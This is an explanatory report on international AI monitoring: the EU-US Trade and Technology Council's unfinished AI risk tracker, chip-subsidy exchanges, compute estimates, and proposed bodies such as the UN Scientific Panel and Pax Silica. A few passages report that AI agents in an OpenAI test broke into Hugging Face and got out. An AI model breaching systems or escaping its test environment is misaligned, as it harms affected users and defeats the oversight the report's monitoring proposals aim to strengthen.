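# International bodies for monitoring AI: the Trade and Technology Council, proposed successors, and what they could observe

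## What a monitoring body for AI is and what it would watch

A monitoring body for AI is an organisation that regularly collects, checks and reports information on AI development in more than one country. The United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states, already do parts of this work, the UN through a scientific panel and the OECD through an observatory. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a ministerial forum, once planned to track AI risks jointly. None of these can enter an AI company to inspect it. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to agree by the following year on a framework for AI risks with independent oversight.

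AI affects people in nearly every country, but a few companies and the governments that host them hold the information about it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, describes this imbalance in its *Preliminary Report*. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. The United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China held 15%. Private firms made 91% of the notable models, so they decide on training data, safeguards and release. Government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

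Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that OpenAI had started, according to *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story carried by Global Issues. Common Dreams reported in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* that OpenAI disclosed the breach in July. The UN Panel warned in its press release on the breach, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that a local failure could spread across national borders. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), the Panel has also noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. This is probably the clearest reason to want an international body as well as good national offices.

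The United States and China, the two main host governments, disagree about whether to create such a body. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). China called for shared global governance (The News International, 2026, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*). A body founded now might have to work without help from the United States, which holds three quarters of the computing power in the Panel's count.

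### The case for governments measuring AI themselves

Much of the thinking behind these proposals goes back to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), a paper about national governments by Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic. Whittlestone and Clark observed that governments steer the economy with inflation figures and plan roads with traffic data, but when AI surprises them they convene some experts, which is slow and ad hoc.

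They then argued that AI is not unusually hard to observe. Researchers publish their papers openly and compete on benchmarks, which are standard tests with public scores. The technologies troubling governments in 2021, such as facial recognition and synthetic video, had already spent well over a decade in research. An office that had followed the benchmark scores could have anticipated them.

Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which means gathering information to reduce uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement to detect changes. Their example was facial recognition. In 2018, two researchers on a project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems, including IBM's and Microsoft's, and found that performance varied with people's gender and skin type. A year later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than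 a hundred systems and also found large disparities. Both were periodic audits, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously.

They also wanted governments to monitor the inputs to research, including compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. They argued that a language model's compute relates directly to its potential for benefit and harm, so anyone using a great deal of compute is likely to deploy a highly capable system. Later proposals to track chips and data centres rest on the same reasoning.

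Universities already publish indexes of AI, but Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments should monitor it too, because outside observatories lack government-level access to country data and may not last, and because officials learn about the technology by measuring it. They also predicted that if governments stayed out, companies would fund measurement to suit themselves. The Scientific Panel's 2026 finding that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems fits that prediction. It is weaker evidence that government monitoring would solve the problem, because several governments have since founded institutes to test AI, and the experts there still depend mostly on what developers hand over.

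Whittlestone and Clark limited their scheme in a footnote, which said governments should not seek more information from companies than "a standard customer" could expect to get. They made an exception for security matters, where they foresaw classified data and confidential exchanges with industry. The limit excluded little while most important systems soon reached the market. Developers have since begun to withhold models that exceed their own risk thresholds, and a government with only a customer's access could not test those models.

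*Information Markets and AI Development* (Clark, 2023) later developed the idea under the name "technical observatories", and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) took up the same question for the British government. Whittlestone and Clark themselves worried most that a measurement office would produce figures no policymaker used, and they advised starting with small pilots tied to a decision somebody has to make.

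### Four kinds of body

A national office can rely on national law, but an international body has only the powers that states give it, so it is useful to sort such bodies by what they are allowed to do.

A forum is a place where officials talk, and its information comes from its participants. One example is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (Global Issues, 2026) described two days of discussion there among governments, companies, academics and civil society.

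An observatory gathers published facts and needs nobody's permission to do so. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory is the standing example.

A scientific panel assesses evidence and reports where experts agree. The UN's Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and publish "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports without needing UN approval for their findings. Its weak point is its supply of evidence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the Panel criticises developers for assessing themselves but bases its own claims about AI capabilities on developers' evidence. A panel that cannot demand documents has few alternatives, but it could at least explain how it corrects for relying on developers, as they ask.

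An inspectorate has a right of entry, which means states agree in advance that its staff may visit and examine sites. No international inspectorate for AI exists. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made that comparison when he and Finland's president proposed an AI institution in September 2026, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

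*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of monitoring, from mild to intrusive. Self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, is the mildest. Next come organisations such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which monitors whether states adopt and enforce good rules without policing each company. Inspection of large data centres is the most intrusive. The paper warns that the more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it may be to get states to agree to it. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because a body that is easier to found will also learn less.

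### The chain from chips to incidents

An AI system has a physical history, and each stage leaves different traces. Chips go into data centres, where developers train models. A developer uses a model internally, may then release it, and at some point something may go wrong.

The chip stage is partly public because a few firms dominate it. The Scientific Panel lists steps in the supply chain where one provider has 80% or more of the world market: ASML in the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in leading-edge chip production, and Nvidia in AI chip design. A monitor therefore has few sellers to watch. Information about who holds which chips is mostly private, and *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for governments to make developers report their hardware stockpiles.

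Data centres are hard to hide. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) lists commercial satellite images, procurement announcements and energy flows among the ways to track them. Observing what the computers inside are doing is harder.

That brings in the training run, the process of fitting a model to data, which occupies many chips for days or months. Its size is usually given in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step on a computer. The total is roughly

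chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds.

Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% of peak for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The run uses about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and twice the chips for half the time would give the same total. An outsider who has counted the chips can calculate the most computation the site could have done, but cannot tell whether the chips did one large run, did twenty small ones, or spent the hundred days answering customers' questions. Only the developer, and perhaps the owner of the data centre, knows that.

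Regulators who want to know about large training runs set a reporting threshold, above which a developer must notify an authority. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* describes a voluntary version, in which developers would report compute needs and test results for new models above some level of compute or general capability.

A finished model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model and examine it. For proprietary models, the Panel lists "Nothing substantial" as open.

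The least visible stage is internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company, whether or not it later releases the model. Nothing has to leave the company, so there may be no product, customer or outside tester. *The Closing Window* describes the worst case, in which officials have no visibility and a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before they knew it existed. The Hugging Face breach also began during a test inside a company, and it came to light because the agents got out.

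Releasing a model makes much about it public at once, because outsiders can then run their own evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Whittlestone and Clark's standard customer can observe no more than this. How people use the model remains private, since the developer holds the usage records. If people can download the model's weights, even the developer cannot see how they use it.

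Incidents are events in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or acted outside its permitted limits. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep public databases of them, but an event that stays within one company appears there only if somebody discloses it. States also have no shared definition of an incident. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, asked the Security Council in September 2026 for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, as Xinhua reported in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

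### What a body may ask for, obtain and confirm

For any proposed body and any stage of the chain, three questions need separate answers: what the body may ask for, what it can obtain, and what it can confirm. Its mandate determines what it may ask for. It can obtain information that is public or that the company or state holding it hands over. A company's or state's own statement of what it has or does is a declaration, and the body can verify it only by checking it against evidence that the declaring party does not control.

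Suppose a developer declares the training run in the example above. A monitoring body may have the right to ask for the figure and still not get it, because the developer claims trade secrets or the host government objects. If the figure arrives, it is unverified until someone compares it with other evidence, such as the site's electricity use. An observatory with no right to request information can still confirm from a satellite image that a new data centre exists.

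Applied to the four kinds of body, the questions come out roughly like this:

| Body | May ask for | Can obtain | Can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Whatever its members put on the agenda | What ministers and companies bring | Very little |
| Observatory | Nothing that anyone must answer | Papers, test scores, satellite images, news | Facts that independent public sources both show |
| Scientific panel | Voluntary contributions | Published evidence and what developers volunteer | Whether that evidence supports a claim |
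| Inspectorate | Whatever its treaty lists, including entry | Records and site access, if the host state keeps its word | Declarations about the sites it can reach |

Checking compliance need not be intrusive. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the easiest check is whether companies have published the documents they promised, followed by whether a developer notified the relevant authority before a release and whether it gave outside assessors access. An observatory could do the first check without new powers, but this would not show whether the documents are true.

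A monitoring body's staff may also learn more than its member states. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let a technical body require tests of models from declared training and study how much capability a given amount of FLOP produces. Member states would get no access to models they did not train unless the owner granted it. Inspectors could therefore know things they are not allowed to tell the governments that fund them.

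## What the Trade and Technology Council could and could not see

A forum is the quickest kind of monitoring body to set up because nobody has to grant it any powers, and some proposals for tracking AI across borders would expand an existing intergovernmental one. The TTC is a good case for studying how much such a forum can learn, because its ministers published long joint statements after most of their meetings. Outsiders can compare what the ministers set out to discover about AI with what they later reported.

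The same audit works for any forum. For each kind of information the members planned to share, the auditor checks whether governments, companies or nobody yet held it at the time. The auditor also notes whether ministers said they "intend to" share it or "have shared" it, since the first is only a plan. The auditor then follows the item through later statements until someone reports it finished or the statements stop mentioning it. This method misses anything that officials exchanged and never announced. But a monitoring body is supposed to report, so its published record is a fair test.

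### Five ministers and ten working groups

According to Brattberg's *Adaptation or Atrophy?*, a policy brief for Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, European officials proposed the council to the incoming Biden administration as one of a series of measures to strengthen transatlantic relations. The EU and the United States founded it at their Brussels summit on 15 June 2021 (European Commission, *EU-US Trade and Technology Council*).

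The Trade and Technology Council first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021. Its co-chairs were US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai, and European Commission executive vice-presidents Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis. Ministers met five more times, in Paris-Saclay in May 2022, outside Washington that December, in Luleå, Sweden, in May 2023, in Washington in January 2024 and in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024.

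Between meetings, officials worked in ten groups covering technology standards, clean technology, supply chains, telecoms and IT security, data and online platforms, misuse of technology, export controls, investment screening, small firms' use of digital tools, and global trade challenges. AI had no group of its own and came mainly under technology standards, where officials had formed an AI subgroup by May 2022.

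The White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021) asked the council's working groups to exchange information, consult and explore. It mentioned no secretariat and no power for either side to require documents from companies or from the other side, and it said the council's work would not prejudice either side's regulatory autonomy. On AI, the two sides planned to discuss tools for measuring trustworthiness, such as accuracy and bias, and to study AI's effect on jobs. The annex on AI does not mention training runs, developers' test results or who owns the chips.

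None of this was binding. The European Commission sent EU member states its *(draft) EU-US Joint Statement of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2022) under the procedure for "non-binding instruments", in the same package as the AI plan.

That draft is also useful because it can be compared with the final text, which the White House published as the *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022). In the draft, the two sides "will" compile and exchange information on digital tools for trade, which became "plan to" in the final version. The draft also says they have "analyzed and exchanged relevant data" on Western medical device companies in China, which became "have started exchanging information". The second change matters more, because it turns a finished joint analysis into one that had barely begun.

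### The risk tracker

The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's one plan for monitoring AI was the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* of December 2022. Its first strand covered shared terms, its second covered technical standards and tools, and its third covered "monitoring and measuring existing and emerging AI risks".

Under the council's Joint Roadmap, officials planned a tracker of AI risks and a set of interoperable tests, whose results either side could use. The tracker would sort risks into categories, drawing on use cases and on data about incidents, impacts and harms. Officials meant to add new risks as they emerged, including those that arise when several AI systems interact and those that experts could predict from new methods before anyone had seen them. On testing, the roadmap sensibly notes that an accuracy score alone is not enough to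 decide whether a system is acceptable to deploy, because that depends on where people use it and what harms and benefits follow.

The plan for carrying this out is much less detailed. In the short term, officials would set up an expert group on monitoring, write its work plan, agree on "the objectives and methodology" for tracking existing risks, and choose a research method for testing emerging ones. In the long term, they would create benchmarks and evaluations and try to forecast future risks. Neither list includes building the tracker. The plan does include a long-term objective to update and maintain the public repository of measurement tools, which belonged to the second strand. It has no dates for the tracker or the repository and doesn't assign an office to run them.

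The Roadmap did not say where the tracker's incident data would come from. Neither the United States nor the European Union then had a general law requiring companies to report AI incidents, and the Roadmap gave officials no new way to obtain such reports. The tracker would therefore probably have relied on press reports, published research and whatever companies volunteered. A public list of risks, kept current by both sides, would still have been useful because it might have shown which harms were becoming more common. But it could not have revealed a dangerous capability in a model that a company had not yet released.

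Officials from the European Commission and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later presented the plan to companies, academics and civil society, who were already asking about ChatGPT. The Commission's one-page record, *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI*, lists continuous risk tracking among the action points. It also states that each side kept its full autonomy and that the TTC would not produce standards.

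Almost six months after the Roadmap came out, the ministers reported in Luleå that they had launched all three expert groups (White House, *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council*, 2023). The groups had issued a list of 65 AI terms, with American and European interpretations and shared definitions, and had mapped each side's part in setting standards. On monitoring, the ministers reported only a plan to "develop a catalogue of existing and emergent risks" that would include generative AI.

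That catalogue is the last sign of the tracker in these statements. The AI passage of the Leuven statement (White House, 2024) reports an updated list of terms but mentions neither a tracker nor a catalogue. Officials may have drafted one and kept it internal, but nothing in the ministers' statements suggests that they delivered it.

| Roadmap item | Last trace in the ministers' statements | State at that point |
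|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | April 2024 | Published in 2023, then updated |
| Map of standards work | May 2023 | Reported as done |
| Public repository of metrics and methods | December 2022 | An aim |
| Tracker of AI risks | May 2023, renamed a catalogue | An intention |
| Interoperable tests | April 2024, as "benchmarks" in a new dialogue | A topic for discussion |

Officials finished only the items they could complete with documents they already had. The others needed either a steady supply of evidence from outside government or staff to run a project year after year, and the council had neither.

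The list of terms still mattered, because two governments cannot combine their incident counts if they count different things. Agreeing on 65 definitions across two legal systems is slow, and it has to happen before any joint monitoring starts. Such agreement is also easy to lose. Since September 2026, the US administration has officially used "super intelligence" for what others call AI.

### A dialogue between two AI offices

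In Leuven, the ministers announced a dialogue between the European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees the EU's AI law for general-purpose models. The Safety Institute was a testing body within NIST and has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The heads of the two offices had already briefed each other on their mandates, and under the dialogue their scientists would exchange information on benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends.

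Having the two offices work together was a better idea than the expert groups. Both had technical staff and a reason to deal with AI developers directly, so each could in principle have contributed something the other lacked. Unlike a shared definition of "risk", a shared finding about how a particular model behaved under testing would have been monitoring.

According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024), the first session took place in Washington on 11 July 2024. The directors of the two offices, Elizabeth Kelly and Lucilla Sioli, led the discussion, which covered watermarking (marking AI-made content so that people can identify it later), governments' own computing infrastructure, and AI for the good of society, chiefly weather modelling. Experts came from the US Department of Energy, the American weather and ocean agency and the European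 weather forecasting centre, among others.

All of that is useful, but it doesn't concern what the most capable models could do. NIST's account of the agenda doesn't include benchmarks or future trends, two of the topics the ministers had named in April, or any mention of the two offices exchanging test results or examining a model together. It lists academics and civil society representatives but no developer. One opening session between two very young offices is limited evidence, and they may well have chosen easy subjects first. They also restated a shared ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety. But the account contains almost nothing about what Europeans and Americans learned from each other about frontier AI through the TTC.

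### Chip shortages and subsidies

The TTC came closest to real monitoring in its work on semiconductors. Chip shortages during the pandemic had hit carmakers and many other industries on both sides of the Atlantic. The US and EU were also preparing to spend heavily on new chip plants, and each worried that the other would outbid it.

In May 2022 the ministers agreed to cooperate on both problems, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022). Officials ran a pilot that summer. In December the Department of Commerce and the European Commission turned the plans into two administrative arrangements, or written understandings between government departments. The first created an early warning mechanism for supply disruptions. The second committed each side to tell the other about its public support for chipmakers.

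By May 2023 the ministers reported work done under both arrangements. Under the first, the two sides had worked out the steps they would take in a disruption and had "shared their assessments" of the current state of the chip supply chain. Under the second, they had started formal exchanges on subsidies, with a channel for cabinet-level consultation if a subsidy race threatened. They had also compared the terms they attach to subsidies, including what information a subsidised company has to hand over. These disclosure terms are relevant to the design of a monitoring body, because a government that pays for part of a factory can make disclosure a condition of the money and learn things it could not easily order a company to reveal.

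The ministers gave one example of the early warning mechanism in use, writing in Leuven that it had "already proven useful in monitoring developments in the gallium and germanium markets". Chipmakers use both metals, and China, the dominant supplier, had begun requiring export licences for them in August 2023. The claim is believable, but these markets were fairly easy to monitor, because Beijing announced the controls openly and anyone can follow metal prices and customs figures. The ministers did not say what either side learned from the other, or what they did as a result.

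I suspect the chip work got further than the AI work mostly because of who held the information. Subsidies are government spending, so the Commission and the Commerce Department could exchange the figures without asking a company for anything. Each also badly wanted the other's figures, and could check at least part of them against public announcements of grants. The AI work had neither advantage, because private firms, nearly all of them American, held the facts worth knowing.

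The Council's view of even semiconductor subsidies and supply chains had gaps. *Opportunities and Pitfalls for U.S.-EU Collaboration on Semiconductor Value Chain Resilience*, a 2022 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, listed several. State and local governments had historically provided most American chip subsidies, and they might not consider themselves bound by a federal arrangement. Supply chains were also harder to map than ministers implied. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, contain hundreds of thousands of components from nearly 800 suppliers around the world, and manufacturers do not always understand the most distant parts of their own supply chains.

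Companies were the larger obstacle. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked chip firms to volunteer data on inventories, raw materials, equipment purchases, delivery times and backlogs. Some were reluctant because they feared losing trade secrets. The administration then warned that it could compel them under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry, and the threat caused a backlash. The CSIS analysts saw little reason to expect chip firms to be happier about sharing the same data with two governments. Europeans worried about American security agencies reading it, and American companies worried about European antitrust officials.

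This seems to me the most useful precedent from the TTC's history for anyone planning to monitor AI. A single government struggled to get supply data from an industry it was about to subsidise, even though it could threaten legal action. A transatlantic council with no legal powers would be asking AI developers for far more sensitive information.

Older "legacy" chips go into cars, machinery and military equipment, and the United States and the EU both feared that Chinese state support would push other producers out of the market. In January 2024 the United States began an industry survey of where these chips end up in supply chains important to national security, and the EU was gathering information too. In Leuven, ministers promised to share "non-confidential information and market intelligence" from this kind of work. That promise would not cover survey answers that companies gave in confidence,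 and EU law on professional secrecy would in any case restrict what the Commission could share. The shared information was therefore bound to be less complete than what each side held itself.

The ministers also announced in Leuven that they intended to extend both chip arrangements for three years. An extension signed that year would run until at least 2027, but it is unclear whether anyone signed one or whether officials still exchange anything under either arrangement. The US government has since put its own effort into Pax Silica, the AI supply chain partnership it launched in December 2025.

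### The case for an informal council

The TTC was poorly equipped to monitor AI. It could not require information, and it had no testers of its own and no permanent staff to follow up on unfinished items after ministerial meetings. It consulted companies as stakeholders but had no access to their models or records.

The TTC could also see little of China's AI development, since even full candour between Brussels and Washington would have revealed little about the models developed there. The two sides did not agree on how to talk about the country. Bermingham reported in the South China Morning Post (*US and EU officials developing guidelines*) that the Luleå statement named China only twice, after EU negotiators had watered the text down. Where the TTC did look at China, as with the medical device companies, it started from what Western businesses told officials.

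Its defenders would answer that a body with inspectors and a treaty would never have existed in 2021, and that an informal one could move fast. Their best evidence is the response to Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, which began five months after the first meeting. The United States and the EU quickly imposed matching export controls, and the ministers called the groundwork they had laid in the TTC "indispensable" to that. They were judging their own forum, but Brattberg also concludes that the council proved its worth in the response to the invasion.

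I find this partly persuasive. Officials who had spent the autumn comparing licensing rules could call each other in February, but the export control group built on an older US-EU dialogue about the same subject, so the TTC was not solely responsible. Critics of the format made a broader version of this point. *The Tech and Trade Council*, from the Brussels trade think tank ECIPE, argued that the two sides had already settled fairly intricate problems, including sanctions and American surveillance in Europe, without a hierarchy of working groups. It compared the TTC to an earlier technical dialogue, the Transatlantic Economic Council, and argued that the TTC had little in common with a negotiation that ends in a deal.

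As with subsidies, governments decide export controls and hold the records, which is what matters for monitoring. By December 2022 the two sides were regularly exchanging information on which exports to Russia and Belarus they had authorised or refused. They were also considering a pilot exchange on the "disposition" of exports between them, meaning what became of the goods after they arrived. That idea deserved more attention than it got. If one government knows what left its ports and another knows what came in and where it went next, each can check the other's exporters against records that those exporters do not control. This is verification in the strict sense, and a body tracing AI chips could use the same method.

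The council worked quickly because its officials were exchanging information they already had. Informality helps a monitor much less when what it needs to observe is inside private companies.

### After Leuven

The council has not held a ministerial meeting since April 2024. By March 2025, analysts at the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) had pointed out that the schedule called for at least one more by then. They doubted that the Trump administration would bother to abolish the council formally. In one of their scenarios, Washington would ignore it until it stopped working, and they thought this was already partly happening.

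The European Commission's *Trade and Technology Council Community*, a website where companies and civil society groups could send their views to the working groups, has a notice saying that the format "is no longer active" and that the site would close on 30 September 2026. The EU also has a separate council of the same name with India. Its ministers met in New Delhi in February 2025, when the transatlantic council was already inactive.

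On 1 April 2026 the Commission announced that it was in talks with Washington to set up a new dialogue on digital technologies and markets, as Agence Europe reported in *European Commission and Washington to launch dialogue to strengthen cooperation*. Later that month the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told Corlin and Tadeo (2026), in *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*, that Washington had little interest in reviving the TTC. He said it did not seem to want a "formal structure" and preferred direct talks on particular issues.

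In June a delegation led by Roberto Viola, the Commission's top technology official, spent several days in Washington. The Commission called the visit a dialogue about a possible future dialogue, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am. A preparatory document listed AI, cybersecurity, the protection of minors online, connectivity, chips and digital trade. Cybersecurity Italia's *Big Tech, nuove tensioni tra UE e Usa per i dazi* quoted the Commission as hoping the visit would be a first step towards something structured.

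The talks came days after President Trump threatened new tariffs on European countries that tax American technology companies and the State Department called the EU's plans for technological sovereignty protectionist. The two sides also wanted different things. The American ambassador to the EU had said in March that Washington wanted Europe's digital rules on the table, while Šefčovič had insisted that the EU could not make concessions on its legislation. The accounts of the agenda do not mention tracking AI risks together.

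Access to the models themselves had meanwhile become a point of friction. The United States had restricted exports of the latest models from Anthropic, an American developer, and had only partly lifted the restrictions when the talks opened. Viola warned that month that such limits could harden Europe's stance by feeding fears that outsiders can switch critical technologies on and off (Dinzeo, 2026, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*). The limits also matter for monitoring, because European governments can no longer count on being able to buy and test the most capable American models. In 2021 it seemed safe to assume that a government could at least buy and test whatever any other customer could buy.

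By August 2026, Scott thought that a loss of trust was blocking cooperation between the EU and the US even where they agreed (*The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*). He traced the loss less to disputes about technology than to the White House's failed attempt to annex Greenland early that year, which made European officials more determined to depend less on the United States. He had heard from people involved while running workshops on digital sovereignty for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. His examples of lost opportunities were children's safety on social media, app stores, and police access to electronic evidence. If allies cannot cooperate openly on such ordinary issues, joint monitoring of frontier AI looks a long way off.

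Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, was more optimistic in September. She said that the differences between American and European regulation were "not so great" in practice, because American courts often end up requiring of companies what European law requires in advance. She also said that most big AI developers were already cooperating voluntarily with the Commission, according to an AFP interview reported in Boursorama's *Régulation de la tech* (2026). If she is right, Europe now learns more about American AI from the companies than it did through the TTC.

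The EU and the US still discuss export controls. EU trade ministers spoke by video with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, on 30 November 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026). ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026) reports that they raised a bill in Congress that would make allies apply US restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Šefčovič complained that allies should agree on such controls together, without any sense of imposition, and said Greer was willing to keep discussing the issue. He also told reporters that Europe's existing controls had allowed no leaks. An exchange of records like the one the TTC considered in 2022 could have tested part of that claim.

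## Choosing the mandate, the members and the host

The Trade and Technology Council is inactive, so anyone planning a monitoring body has to choose between forums that governments set up for other purposes and institutions that have only been proposed. The table compares seven arrangements as of early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Main function | Members | Access to information | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
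| Wider TTC | Comparing definitions, subsidies and trade data | The EU, the US and whoever they invite | What member governments already hold | No ministerial meeting since April 2024 |
| Pax Silica | Securing AI supply chains | 25 signatories by August 2026 | What members volunteer, perhaps shipping records | Active, with five working groups proposed |
| US-China channel | Warning each other of serious AI incidents | Two governments | What each side chooses to tell | Not operational by mid-November 2026 |
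| Global AI Observatory | Pooling facts, incidents and forecasts | Governments, scientific bodies, universities | Public data, volunteered reports, whistleblowers | Proposal from 2023 |
| UN Scientific Panel | Assessing evidence | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Published and volunteered evidence | First assessment in July 2026 |
| Norwegian-Finnish institution | Standards, verification, meetings when AI crosses thresholds | UN member states | Undecided | Call with 22 endorsers |
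| Scientists' oversight body | Containment standards and an incident registry | Undecided | Reports of significant security incidents | Open letter from October 2026 |

### Reopening the council with more members

A wider TTC would have the same tools as the old one: working groups, joint statements and written arrangements between government departments. Only some of these work better with more countries.

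Adding members would help most with comparing export records. The EU and the United States considered such a comparison in 2022, which would have involved only one pair of records. Ten members would have 45 pairs, and officials could spot a shipment of AI chips that left one member and never arrived in another. The early warning arrangement for chips would also gain from Japan, whose companies supply much of the world's chipmaking material, and from South Korea, which makes many of its memory chips. Shared definitions would be harder to agree on, because every additional legal system would have to accept them.

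The AI risk tracker would gain very little from new members. Officials never had a source of evidence about models to put into it, and most countries that might join have no more of that evidence than Brussels does. Britain is an exception, since its AI Security Institute tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. But a developer that lets one government test a model has not necessarily agreed to share the results with ten governments.

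A wider council would therefore monitor chips fairly well but AI models poorly. It would also need the United States, which, according to Šefčovič, has no interest in a formal structure with the EU.

### Pax Silica

The United States has built a wider forum anyway, around supply chains. Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the think tank ITIF. The European Commission announced that the EU had joined in June in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). A separate 2026 text, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35 signatories.

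Pax Silica's members control much of the chip supply chain. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, from June 2026, includes the United States and the Netherlands, the home countries of Nvidia and the lithography firm ASML, in its list of members. Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC has its headquarters, and China are not on the list.

Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state who runs the initiative, said at the June meeting that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He also announced Pax Pass, a scheme for members that ship valuable AI goods through Panama, which combines pre-approved processing with cargo verification and an AI risk assessment. Helberg presented it as a way to speed up trade, but it might be the best monitoring instrument Pax Silica has. Officials who verify a cargo of chips learn how many there are,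 who sent them and who is due to receive them. Members would still have to agree to keep and pool those records.

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, as listed in Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Tulsa Today printed the full text with a State Department note that proposes five working groups. Their subjects are:

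- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the adoption of super intelligence (SI), the administration's term for AI, in key sectors
- supply chain cooperation
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs
- SI security and resilience

In the declaration, the ten governments describe the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect and call this protection "a shared endeavor". They make no promises to each other about training runs, test results or incidents. They list the unauthorised exposure of data flowing through ports, networks and digital platforms as a danger, so they are more concerned with protecting information than with sharing it.

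The group on security and resilience could still become useful if its members decided that an AI agent breaking out of a test counts as a security matter, because they would then have a reason to exchange incident reports. The American and British governments, whose institutes test the most advanced models, would both take part.

The EU did not sign in San Francisco. Three days before the ceremony, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries had raised concerns about vague definitions in the draft, the word "superintelligence" and the risks to their regulatory autonomy. According to Key4biz's *Pax Silica, l'UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA* (2026), some European governments thought that a loose definition of "sensitive technologies" would let Washington impose restrictions and then ask its allies to follow.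 They had in mind the AI Diffusion Framework of 2025, under which the Biden administration planned to limit access to the most advanced AI chips in several countries, including some EU members. The Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect. The EU also feared that the group on innovation-friendly policy would become a way to put pressure on its AI law.

On 11 November, EU governments gave the Commission a mandate to negotiate, but it was not certain that they would let it sign in time. The Commission had asked for a note explaining that in the EU "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence. The final text has a similar footnote, which says that the term refers to artificial intelligence "for some participants". European negotiators may have won that point without signing. The footnote does not say what the other participants mean by the term, which would cause trouble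 if the working groups ever tried to count incidents.

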